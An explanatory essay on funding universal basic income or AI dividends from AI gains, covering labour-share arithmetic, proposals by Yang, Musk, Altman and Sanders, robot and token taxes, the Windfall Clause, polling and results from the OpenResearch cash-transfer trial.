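# Should the gains from AI fund universal basic income or AI dividends?

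## Why AI might call for a universal payment, and who disagrees

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. An AI dividend is a payment to every citizen financed from AI-related profits, taxes or shareholdings; it may be small and may vary from year to year. Both respond to the worry that AI could move income from people who work to people who own companies, chips and data centres, since most people own little of any of these. Philosophers were arguing for universal payments long before computers existed. Several heads of AI companies now back some version of them, Knight (2026) reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* for the Basic Income Earth Network, a charity that studies and promotes UBI. In South Korea, where a boom in AI chips has boosted government revenue, politicians are already arguing over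 what to do with the money.

### Labour share and capital share

National income consists of the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which owners receive as profit, interest and rent. If these shares stay constant, total pay grows at the same rate as output.

Machines can reduce the share of income that goes to workers. A company employs a person as long as the work brings in more than the wage. Once software does the same work for less, the company can lay off the worker or offer a wage that competes with the software. The savings go to the company's owners, to the firms that sell it software and computing, or to customers if competition forces prices down. Workers who lose their jobs look for work that machines cannot yet do, and the added competition for those jobs holds down pay there too. But demand for workers can also rise, because customers who pay less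 for one product have more to spend on others, some of which need human labour, and because new technologies create new occupations.

Total pay equals output multiplied by the labour share. If the share falls from *a* to *b*, total pay drops unless output grows by at least *a*/*b* − 1. For example, if the share falls from 60% to 40%, output must grow by 50% to keep total pay the same.

Imagine an economy of 100 workers who own nothing and 10 owners who do no paid work, with all sums in dollars of constant purchasing power:

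| | Output | Labour share | Pay per worker | Income per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | 60% | $60,000 | $400,000 |
| AI mostly replaces workers | $15 million | 35% | $52,500 | $975,000 |
| AI mostly assists workers | $15 million | 45% | $67,500 | $825,000 |

Where AI mostly replaces workers, the economy grows by half, but each worker's income falls by an eighth. Paying each of the 110 people $7,500 would bring the workers back to $60,000 and cost $825,000, about 8.5% of the owners' income. Growth can therefore make compensation affordable, but it doesn't guarantee that workers receive any. In real economies, though, many workers hold shares through their pensions, and owners may respond to a tax by investing less or moving away.

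### Three claims that need separating

People who want to share AI's gains usually make some combination of three claims: that AI will destroy many jobs, that it will enrich owners even if jobs remain, and that everyone has a right to a share because AI grew out of common knowledge. Each claim could be true without the others, and each supports a different kind of payment.

If AI destroys many jobs, the people who need money will be those who lost their work, and a government could in principle pay only them. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports a broader argument from the futurist Martin Ford. Most consumers get their purchasing power from wages, so if jobs stop supplying it, something else must, or businesses will run out of customers. Ford's argument is about a shortage of demand, which the United States does not have at present. According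 to the economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, the AI boom arrived in an economy already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above target. In those conditions, cheques for everyone would mostly push up prices and interest rates unless taxes took a similar amount of money out of the economy.

The claim about owners could hold even without unemployment. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, write that AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially any human job, might leave many people unable to earn a living. But even if plenty of well-paid jobs survived, they write, the capital share could rise a great deal and inequality with it. This is the case in the table above where workers gain $7,500 each and owners more than double their income. There are already signs of this in the stock market. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's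 Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. However, share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Anyone who accepts this claim has reason to support taxing capital or spreading its ownership, even while everyone still has a job.

Some advocates make a moral argument that everyone is owed a payment because AI was built on shared human knowledge. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of AI's effects. Scott Santens, a UBI campaigner, made it in a July 2026 reply to the pollster Data for Progress: "all our work went into the AI training sets". Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a public fund to take half the stock of the largest AI firms, reasons similarly (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).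 If they are right, a person whom AI never harmed has as good a claim to payment as a translator who lost work to it. But the argument doesn't establish how large the payment should be. Drug companies and carmakers also build on centuries of shared science, and ordinary taxes already collect something for that. The argument also fits poorly with a national dividend, since the training text came from all over the world but only people in one country would be paid.

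### Yang's Freedom Dividend and its cost

The best-known American proposal predates the current AI boom. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, argued that automation had already eliminated many jobs in manufacturing towns and would next replace drivers, shop staff and call-centre workers. His Freedom Dividend would have paid every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded partly by a 10% value-added tax, which businesses pay at each stage of production and largely pass on to consumers. Yang favoured this tax because technology companies can book profits abroad more easily than they can hide sales. In a 2019 debate, he said that savings on prisons, homelessness services and emergency care, together with a healthier population, would raise GDP by $700 billion.

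Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States would have a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion, between 9 and 10% of GDP. Leaving out non-citizens, as Yang did, lowers that to just under $3 trillion. His campaign expected about $800 billion from the value-added tax, so most of the money would have had to come from elsewhere.

The net cost is smaller, because many people who receive the payment also hand it back in tax. Take five adults who each get $12,000, financed by an extra 20% tax on all their other income:

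| Other income | Payment | Extra tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| $160,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The government pays out $60,000 and collects $60,000, but the net transfer from the two richer adults to the other three is $24,000. At the same ratio, the net transfer within the $3.2 trillion program would be about $1.3 trillion, though the real figure depends on the tax and on how unequal incomes are. Under a 10% value-added tax that businesses passed on in full, a person would have to spend $120,000 a year, before tax, to pay as much in tax as they received.

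A means-tested benefit can produce the same result. It would start at $12,000, shrink by 20 cents for each dollar earned until it reached zero at $60,000, and be financed by a 20% tax on income above $60,000. All five adults would have the same net income as in the table, but the programme would appear in the budget at $24,000. Much of the disagreement over whether a country can afford a UBI is therefore about how the budget records it.

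Both versions, however, take an extra 20 cents from every additional dollar a person earns. Someone who already pays 25% on extra earnings would keep 55 cents of the next dollar instead of 75. If people respond by working less, the tax raises less than the table shows, and netting payments against taxes does not remove that loss.

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk has gone much further than Yang. On 17 April 2026 he wrote on X that a "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" (The Washington Times, 2026). He said it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money ...". When users asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk answered that output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes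 ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. He has also said that work will be optional in under 20 years, perhaps in as few as 10.

The inflation claim follows the textbook rule that, if people spend money at an unchanged pace, prices rise by roughly the growth of money minus the growth of output. If a government creates 15% more money in a year when output grows by 3%, inflation is about 12%. For Musk's cheques to avoid causing inflation, output has to grow at least as fast as the money does, and the extra output has to exist by the time people spend the cheques. The size of the payment relative to the economy also matters. Paying $100,000 to every US adult would take about four-fifths of today's GDP. If output were ten times larger, it would take 8%, a smaller share than Yang's plan would take now.

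Even then, the rule applies only to average prices. If robots made cars and clothes almost free, people with large incomes would have more money left to bid up the price of whatever stayed scarce, such as land in central London. Widerquist, a scholar sympathetic to UBI, still calls the inflation forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

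Musk's plan also leaves the robots with their present owners. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income.”* pointed out that he would be one of the largest owners, referring to his company's Optimus robots. The population would then depend on the state remaining willing to pay and the owners remaining willing to be taxed. Trammell and Ho explain that this troubles people because democracy and the welfare state grew up when industry needed workers, who could strike, and that leverage disappears once machines do the work. They think the worry may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly. Their reply is fair, but today's pensioners vote alongside relatives whose work the economy still needs.

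Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved away from relying on cash. In 2021, he proposed dividends funded by a tax on companies and land, but in May 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that fixed payments alone would not be enough and that citizens should hold a stake in AI's output.

### How economists divide

Confident forecasts of mass unemployment come mainly from people who run AI companies. Economists who take lasting displacement seriously tend to make conditional claims, and so does Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a 2026 essay that Knight quotes, he wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a UBI. Some politicians want to move sooner. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the British minister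 Jason Stockwood has called for a UBI to cushion job losses from AI.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), two Harvard economists, work through several long-term scenarios instead of picking one forecast. The scenarios combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share, and the two economists put most value on policies that would work well in all of them. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by several tests, including a similar one. A UBI large enough to replace wages does badly on that test because it would be a very expensive mistake if jobs survived. An AI dividend does better because it grows only when AI profits do, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on.

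Other economists expect people to find new work and would rather help them do so. In 2016, when he chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, Furman argued that training and help with job search would be a better response to automation than a UBI. In his November 2026 analysis, he found little sign that AI has begun to displace workers. He estimates that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised US GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He calls the signs that AI is raising productivity "debatable and not large". Four Federal Reserve economists reached much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found small and mixed effects on the labour market, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

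*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, from the geekway newsletter, disagrees about productivity, arguing that AI is already raising its growth, though it concedes that "probably here" would have been a more careful title. It reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson bet fellow economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth outside farming and government would average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029. If Brynjolfsson wins, the country will have more to share, but labour's share of income could still rise or fall.

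Some people who prefer work to cash also doubt retraining. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, notes that American programs for workers who lost their jobs to imports have a poor record, and would do even worse if there were fewer private jobs to retrain for. He wants governments to design a jobs guarantee, which would offer a public job to anyone who needs one. Wage insurance, a more modest option, pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay.

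Another objection is that a UBI spreads money too thinly. A budget of $300 billion a year would give every US adult about $1,130, or 10 million displaced workers $30,000 each. Furman argued in 2016 that replacing existing benefits with a universal grant would move money away from the poorest, who get the most from those benefits. That objection is strong against a UBI that replaces the welfare system but much weaker against one added to it and financed by taxes on high incomes, as the five-adult example shows. Targeting also has problems. An agency would have to decide whether a worker lost a job because of AI or because of a business downturn, and graduates who never found a job would have no job loss to show. People who keep their jobs at lower pay would get nothing.

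### What the public wants

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the polling firm CivicScience of more than 7,300 US adults, who expected AI to grow the economy but not employment. What they want done about this depends a good deal on the question they are asked.

In a Gallup survey of over 10,000 adults from April to June 2019, 43% of Americans supported a UBI as a way to help workers displaced by AI, compared with 77% of adults in Britain and 75% in Canada. In an earlier Gallup poll, 48% of Americans favoured and 52% opposed a minimum income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which is not a universal payment. Support is higher in more recent polls about a UBI funded by AI or technology companies. Data for Progress reported in July 2026 that 59% of voters would back a tax on AI companies to fund a UBI. In a Heartland/Rasmussen poll,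 62% of voters and 60% of conservatives supported a UBI paid for by technology companies, according to a hostile opinion article in The Western Journal.

When pollsters offer both, respondents prefer help with work to cash. In the Data for Progress poll, 74% would spend the AI tax on job training. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 US adults surveyed on 6–16 March favoured a federal job for anyone who wants one, paid for by raising income tax by 5% on those earning over $200,000. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a much larger exercise, in which the firm Blue Rose Research tested 79 policies, showed respondents short arguments for and against, and allowed no "undecided" answer. Training and labour-market policies were clearly more popular than income support. ITIF's *Polling as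 Propaganda* (2026) dismisses an earlier AI survey by Blue Rose as Democratic Party messaging.

Respondents to a US survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) most often chose a tax on AI companies and data centres, returned as "an AI dividend payment to all Americans". It was picked by 39.9%, and free retraining came second at 37.3%, a gap smaller than the 3.1-point margin of error. The survey ran from 3 to 8 June 2026 and asked 1,000 adults to tick every policy they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt on AI.

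Evidence from outside the United States is more limited. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* draws on a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. They were recruited online and were mostly under 35, so the results don't represent any country's population. Respondents preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" to a "Guaranteed Income Society" by 52% to 39%. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% cited the shared human knowledge behind AI and 32% cited compensation for lost jobs. Asked what their community should get if AI automates many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. Yet 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash directly to people. The project suspects that respondents like public services but distrust the governments that would run them.

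Most US adults in one poll supported partial public ownership of AI firms. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted on 18–19 June, asked about a senator's bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the 849 people who read about an unnamed senator and 64% among the 841 who read that the senator was Sanders. With groups that small, the difference could be due to chance. Respondents could choose from two answers in favor and two against, but could not say they were unsure. In the group that saw no name, most supporters chose "somewhat support", which made up 48% of the group's answers.

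## Raising the money: taxes, public shareholdings and company pledges

A government could pay for a UBI or an AI dividend by taking half the stock of AI companies, or by taxing robots, AI use, consumer spending or profits. Some researchers want companies to promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. These methods differ in how soon they raise money and in who loses if the AI boom ends badly.

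### The robot tax

In a 2017 interview with Quartz, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that a company that replaces a factory worker earning $50,000 with a robot should pay about as much tax as the worker did. He wanted the tax to slow automation and to fund care for the elderly and smaller school classes, rather than cash for everyone.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied that he saw no reason to single out robots. Check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also do work that people once did. He added that automation often improves products as well as cutting costs, and that a tax could drive production abroad. Software makes it even harder to define a robot, because nobody can count the "robots" in a program that thousands of employees use for part of their day. If a tax makes machines more expensive, companies buy fewer of them and each worker produces less,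 which leaves less to share.

Defenders of the tax answer that tax codes already favour machines. The economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a worker will take a job for $45,000 after tax. At a 25% tax rate, the employer has to spend $60,000. A machine that costs $50,000 a year comes to $52,500 with a 5% tax, so the employer buys the machine even though the worker would be cheaper without taxes. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a robot tax as one that brings the tax rate on automated labour close to the rate on human labour.

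This is a good argument for treating the two alike, but a government could also do that by cutting taxes on pay, which would raise no money for a dividend. Economists who favour a robot tax tend to want a small one. Costinot and Werning calculated in 2022 that the best rate would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value.

### From taxing pay to taxing spending and capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes could still raise money as AI takes over more of the work. Rich countries now rely mainly on taxing pay. Irwin and colleagues reproduce the two economists' formula for the most that such a tax can raise, as a share of output:

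(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the maximum is 46% of output. The maximum drops to 18% if the labour share falls to 20%, and to just under 5% if the labour share falls to 5%.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax spending instead, as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. They show that a constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on pay combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. By their formula, a tax that adds 25% to all prices is equivalent to taking 20% of pay and of existing wealth. Someone who lives off AI shares therefore pays too. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend.

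A spending tax stops working if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest almost all the output. In that case, the two economists would tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, because anything people take now can't grow further. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4% of the capital (not the profit) each year, which equals the rate at which people discount the future. If people care more about keeping consumption even over time, and capital earns 20% a year, the best rate rises to about 11%, because people in the future will be much richer anyway.

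A tax on "rents", meaning returns above what investors needed to invest, would not discourage investment at any stage. AI companies with little competition may earn large rents. But an investor who backed ten start-ups and lost everything on nine needs a huge return from the tenth, so a tax office can't tell from a high profit alone whether a company is earning rents.

Dario Amodei has suggested paying for income support with taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. These taxes would target the right people, but the money might come late. A company that makes no profit pays no profit tax. In the United States, shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and heirs owe nothing on gains made during the previous owner's lifetime. A founder whose shares rise in value by $10 billion can borrow against them instead of selling and owe no tax on the gain.

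### The token tax

AI companies can charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution, adding, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." Irwin and colleagues develop the idea into a surcharge at the point of sale. A 10% rate would add 10 cents to each dollar of tokens. The surcharge would raise money as soon as people used AI, whether or not the seller made a profit. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

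A token tax that follows Korinek and Lockwood would fall only on final consumers, because taxing what businesses use in production discourages investment. A company could therefore replace its call centre with AI agents and pay no token tax on them. Exempting businesses also leaves little to tax. A 10% tax would raise enough to give each of 265 million US adults $1,000 a year only if consumers spent $2.65 trillion a year on AI.

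Enforcement is difficult too. A company can split the same text into tokens in several ways and report the lowest count, and many models produce hidden reasoning that an auditor can't see. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts. Where that fails, tax offices would charge a standard amount based on average use, and inspect the model itself only as a last resort. They concede that nobody yet knows how to do either the provider checks or the standard charge reliably. Customers who run open models on their own computers would be even harder to tax, and the United States could retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Korinek and Lockwood advise collecting token taxes through existing value-added tax, which would avoid much of the counting because tax offices could check bills instead.

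### Altman's 2021 share levy

In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to every citizen over 18. Altman put the payment at about $13,500 a year after a decade:

| | Companies | Land | Total |
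|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| 2.5% levy | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Half of that comes from the assumed doubling, and without it the payment would be $6,800. Only the $5,100 from land would be cash. The rest would be shares, which people would have to sell to pay rent, and if most sold at once, share prices would fall.

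The assumed 15% fall also looks too small. Land that earns $4 a year in rent is worth $100 to buyers who want a 4% return. If they still want 4% after paying a 2.5% levy, the rent has to equal 6.5% of the price, so the price falls to about $62, a drop of 38%. If all the assets in the table fell by that much, the payment would be about $9,800. For the levy to cause a drop of only 15%, assets would have to earn about 14% a year before the levy.

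Altman saw that companies might stay private, move abroad or pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. He suggested taxing firms according to their American revenue and letting large private ones build up a tax debt until they went public. He would also delay the full rate until GDP had grown by 50%, which took 13 years the last time. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Kent Smetters argues in general against taxing assets that are hard to sell, such as start-ups, and prefers a broad sales or value-added tax. Companies that pay in shares don't need to find cash, but someone still has to value the private ones. The land tax also faces a legal obstacle, because the US Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, and a land tax is the classic example of a direct tax.

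Santens, the UBI campaigner, proposes a similar levy of 1.5% a year in new shares on companies with more than $100 million in revenue or value. He opposes building up a large public fund first and wants "a faucet" that pays out continuously.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the Sanders bill

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a newsletter essay, calls the fund perhaps the most substantive idea in the document but objects that OpenAI didn't commit a dollar to it. OpenAI wrote only that companies and policymakers should work together to decide how to provide the initial money.

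News emerged in July that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate the shares. The stake would be worth $42.5 billion at a valuation of $850 billion (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). If the government paid out 5% of that each year, each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would get about $6 a year. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join.

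Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more, and his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would require every company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales to hand half its stock to a public fund as a tax. The tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and companies with other lines of business would have to split them off. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member commission to vote the fund's shares. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual payout of 5% would give everyone more than $1,000.

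The sum is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. But paying this out would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support. 5% of a half share is 2.5% of the companies' value, the same yearly rate Altman proposed.

Turning shares into cheques is harder, because many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends and the fund would have to sell stock. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, the public's stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in a decade. Sanders says "We're not going to lose any money" if the bubble bursts, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they lost half their value, the yearly payment would drop to about $515, and people who relied on the money would feel that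 as a loss.

### Objections to a public stake

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). There is a serious economic argument behind the complaint. Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise levy on existing wealth impractical, because investors would fear expropriation and expect another levy later. In theory, such a levy does less damage than a yearly tax on the returns to that wealth, because people can't undo investments they have already made.

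The Sanders levy would apply again to each new company that reached $200 million in AI sales. A founder whose company grew from $199 million to $200 million in AI sales would lose half of it, which gives growing companies a strong reason to stay small or sell early. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect firms to move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that left if its managers stayed in the United States or its shareholders remained mostly the same, but it would not tax one founded abroad.

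Republicans control Congress, and Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass. But Trump likes the idea of a public stake and said it would make Americans rich. Industry supporters have talked about a stake of 1–5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

Even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to let OpenAI release a model that regulators might want to stop, as Axios pointed out. News of the 5% offer came days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, though Altman had raised the idea months earlier. Governments do regulate industries that bring them money. Many, for example, tax tobacco heavily and restrict its sale. But the conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would shrink by about $100.

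### What Alaska and Norway do differently

Supporters of public AI funds often cite two that grew out of oil. Alaska's constitution sets aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for its Permanent Fund. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and its fund has become the biggest owner of shares in Europe, as Zuckerman (2026) explains in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

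| | Value | Value per resident | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $89 billion | about $120,000 | $1,000 each in 2025 |
| Norway's fund | over $2 trillion | over $390,000 | public spending, no cheques |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | about $20,600 | about $1,030 each |

Paying out 5% of Alaska's fund would give each resident about $6,000, but legislators spend most of the money they draw from it on public services. The dividend was $1,312 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), and fell by almost a quarter over the next two years. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund each year through the ordinary budget.

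Both funds turn income from one industry into shares in many others. Norway's invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, so a crash in one sector does limited harm. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood see some merit in public AI shareholdings as insurance, because if AI disappoints, the shares will pay little but most people will still have their jobs. This insurance fails if AI replaces workers while competition between AI companies keeps their profits low. The savings would then go to customers through lower prices, and the fund would have little to pay out just when people needed it.

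Norway also had budget surpluses to save, while the United States borrows heavily. Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right warn that buying shares would push the country further into debt. Donated shares would not add to the debt.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed binding pledge by AI firms to give away a rising share of profits once these reach a set fraction of world output. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute set it out in 2020, with brackets that they offered only as an illustration. Here is what a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe if world output were $120 trillion:

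| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% of world output (first $120 billion) | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% ($120 billion to $1.2 trillion) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% ($1.2 trillion to $12 trillion) | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would give away about $171 billion (8.5% of its profit), or about $21 for each person in the world. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $800 million. Signing therefore costs a company little today, which is much of the clause's appeal, but the money may never come.

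If the pledge did fall due, the company would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or spend them on new data centres, leaving little profit to share. Shareholders could sue directors for giving the money away, though O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law would probably allow the pledge. Enforcing the pledge would also require someone with the legal right to sue and enough power to make the company comply. A company earning several percent of world output might be richer than most of the governments trying to enforce the contract.

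### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It still appoints the company's directors.

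The public may gain or lose from the change, depending on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion. If OpenAI ended up worth $850 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $221 billion from a 26% stake. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from the stake, not counting its right to extra shares.

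Critics, including former employees, objected that OpenAI was giving investors the wealth it had promised to humanity if profits became enormous, which was when the promise mattered most. Altman answered in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed a lot of capital, and part of a large investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Both sides have a point. Without that capital, there might have been no enormous profit to share, but OpenAI was able to drop the promise before it had cost investors anything. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and let the change go ahead.

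### Profits and share values

Anthropic shows how much depends on whether a government collects from profits or from share values. In November 2026, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, even though it had made an operating loss in its latest quarter. Suppose it takes in $68 billion in revenue over a year and makes no operating profit. The different methods would then raise these amounts from Anthropic in that year:

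| Method | Calculation | Amount | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | no operating profit | $0 | $0 |
| Windfall Clause | no operating profit | $0 | $0 |
| Amodei's 3% of revenue | 3% of $68 billion | $2 billion | $6 |
| Altman's levy | 2.5% of $1.75 trillion | $44 billion in shares | $129 |
| Sanders's fund | 5% of $875 billion | $44 billion | $129 |

The gap exists because investors are paying for profits they expect in future years. A profit tax raises money only when those profits arrive, while a share levy takes part of the claim to them now. The $44 billion becomes cash only if someone buys the shares, and the buyers would be betting on the same future profits. The amount also depends on the share price on the day of the levy. If Anthropic's shares fell by a third, Altman's levy would bring in about $29 billion.

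## What cash has done in trials, and the alternatives to cash

Researchers have run many trials of payments that, like a UBI, people don't have to work for. The largest in the United States grew out of the debate about AI. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directs that trial, told Onello in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?* that Sam Altman originally wanted to find ways to soften AI-related job losses.

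### The OpenResearch study

Rhodes works for OpenResearch, a nonprofit research organisation. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. A lottery decided who received which amount. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes below three times the official poverty line. Those incomes averaged $29,900 a year, so the larger payment added about 40%.

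In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) combined surveys with employers' reports to state agencies. The table gives estimates from their January 2026 revision, with 95% confidence ranges calculated from their standard errors. Income figures exclude the payments.

| | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share employed | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
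| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Wages and salary per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Household income per year | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,400 |
| Reported spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

The fall in employment is 2.3 percentage points in the surveys alone and 6.6 percentage points in employers' records alone. The researchers suspect that people overstated the fall in household income when asked for a single total, so they prefer an estimate of $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each extra dollar received. Of this, $1,800 was the recipient's own income. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. After the payments ended, the gaps in employment and earnings shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

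Recipients reported spending less than a third of the extra $950 a month. People tend to under-report spending in surveys, and after adjusting for this, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 56 to 74 cents of each dollar went on goods and services. The largest shares went on food, housing and cars. Savings rose a little, but so did debt. The August 2024 version estimated that net worth fell by about $1,000 and ruled out a rise of more than $5,700, which is a sixth of the $34,200 that recipients got over three years beyond what the comparison group received. The latest version describes the effect on net worth as near zero.

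The effects on health were mostly short-lived. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security in the first year, but the mental health gains were gone by the second year and the food security gains by the end of the three-year trial. Recipients used more hospital, emergency and dental care and spent about $20 more a month on medical care. Their physical health did not improve, and the study rules out a gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations on its overall index, a very small effect. But participants were about 30 on average, and three years is a short time for better care to prevent disease. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to rule out even a 79% reduction.

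Recipients also felt better about their finances at first. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, their scores for financial well-being were nearly 8% higher than the comparison group's in the first year, 6% higher in the second and about the same in the third. One recipient explained that the payments she would use in an emergency were about to end. A permanent payment would remove that worry. But worry about payments ending can't easily explain why the mental health gains disappeared in the second year, when people still had at least a year of payments to come.

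### Why supporters and critics disagree about the fall in work

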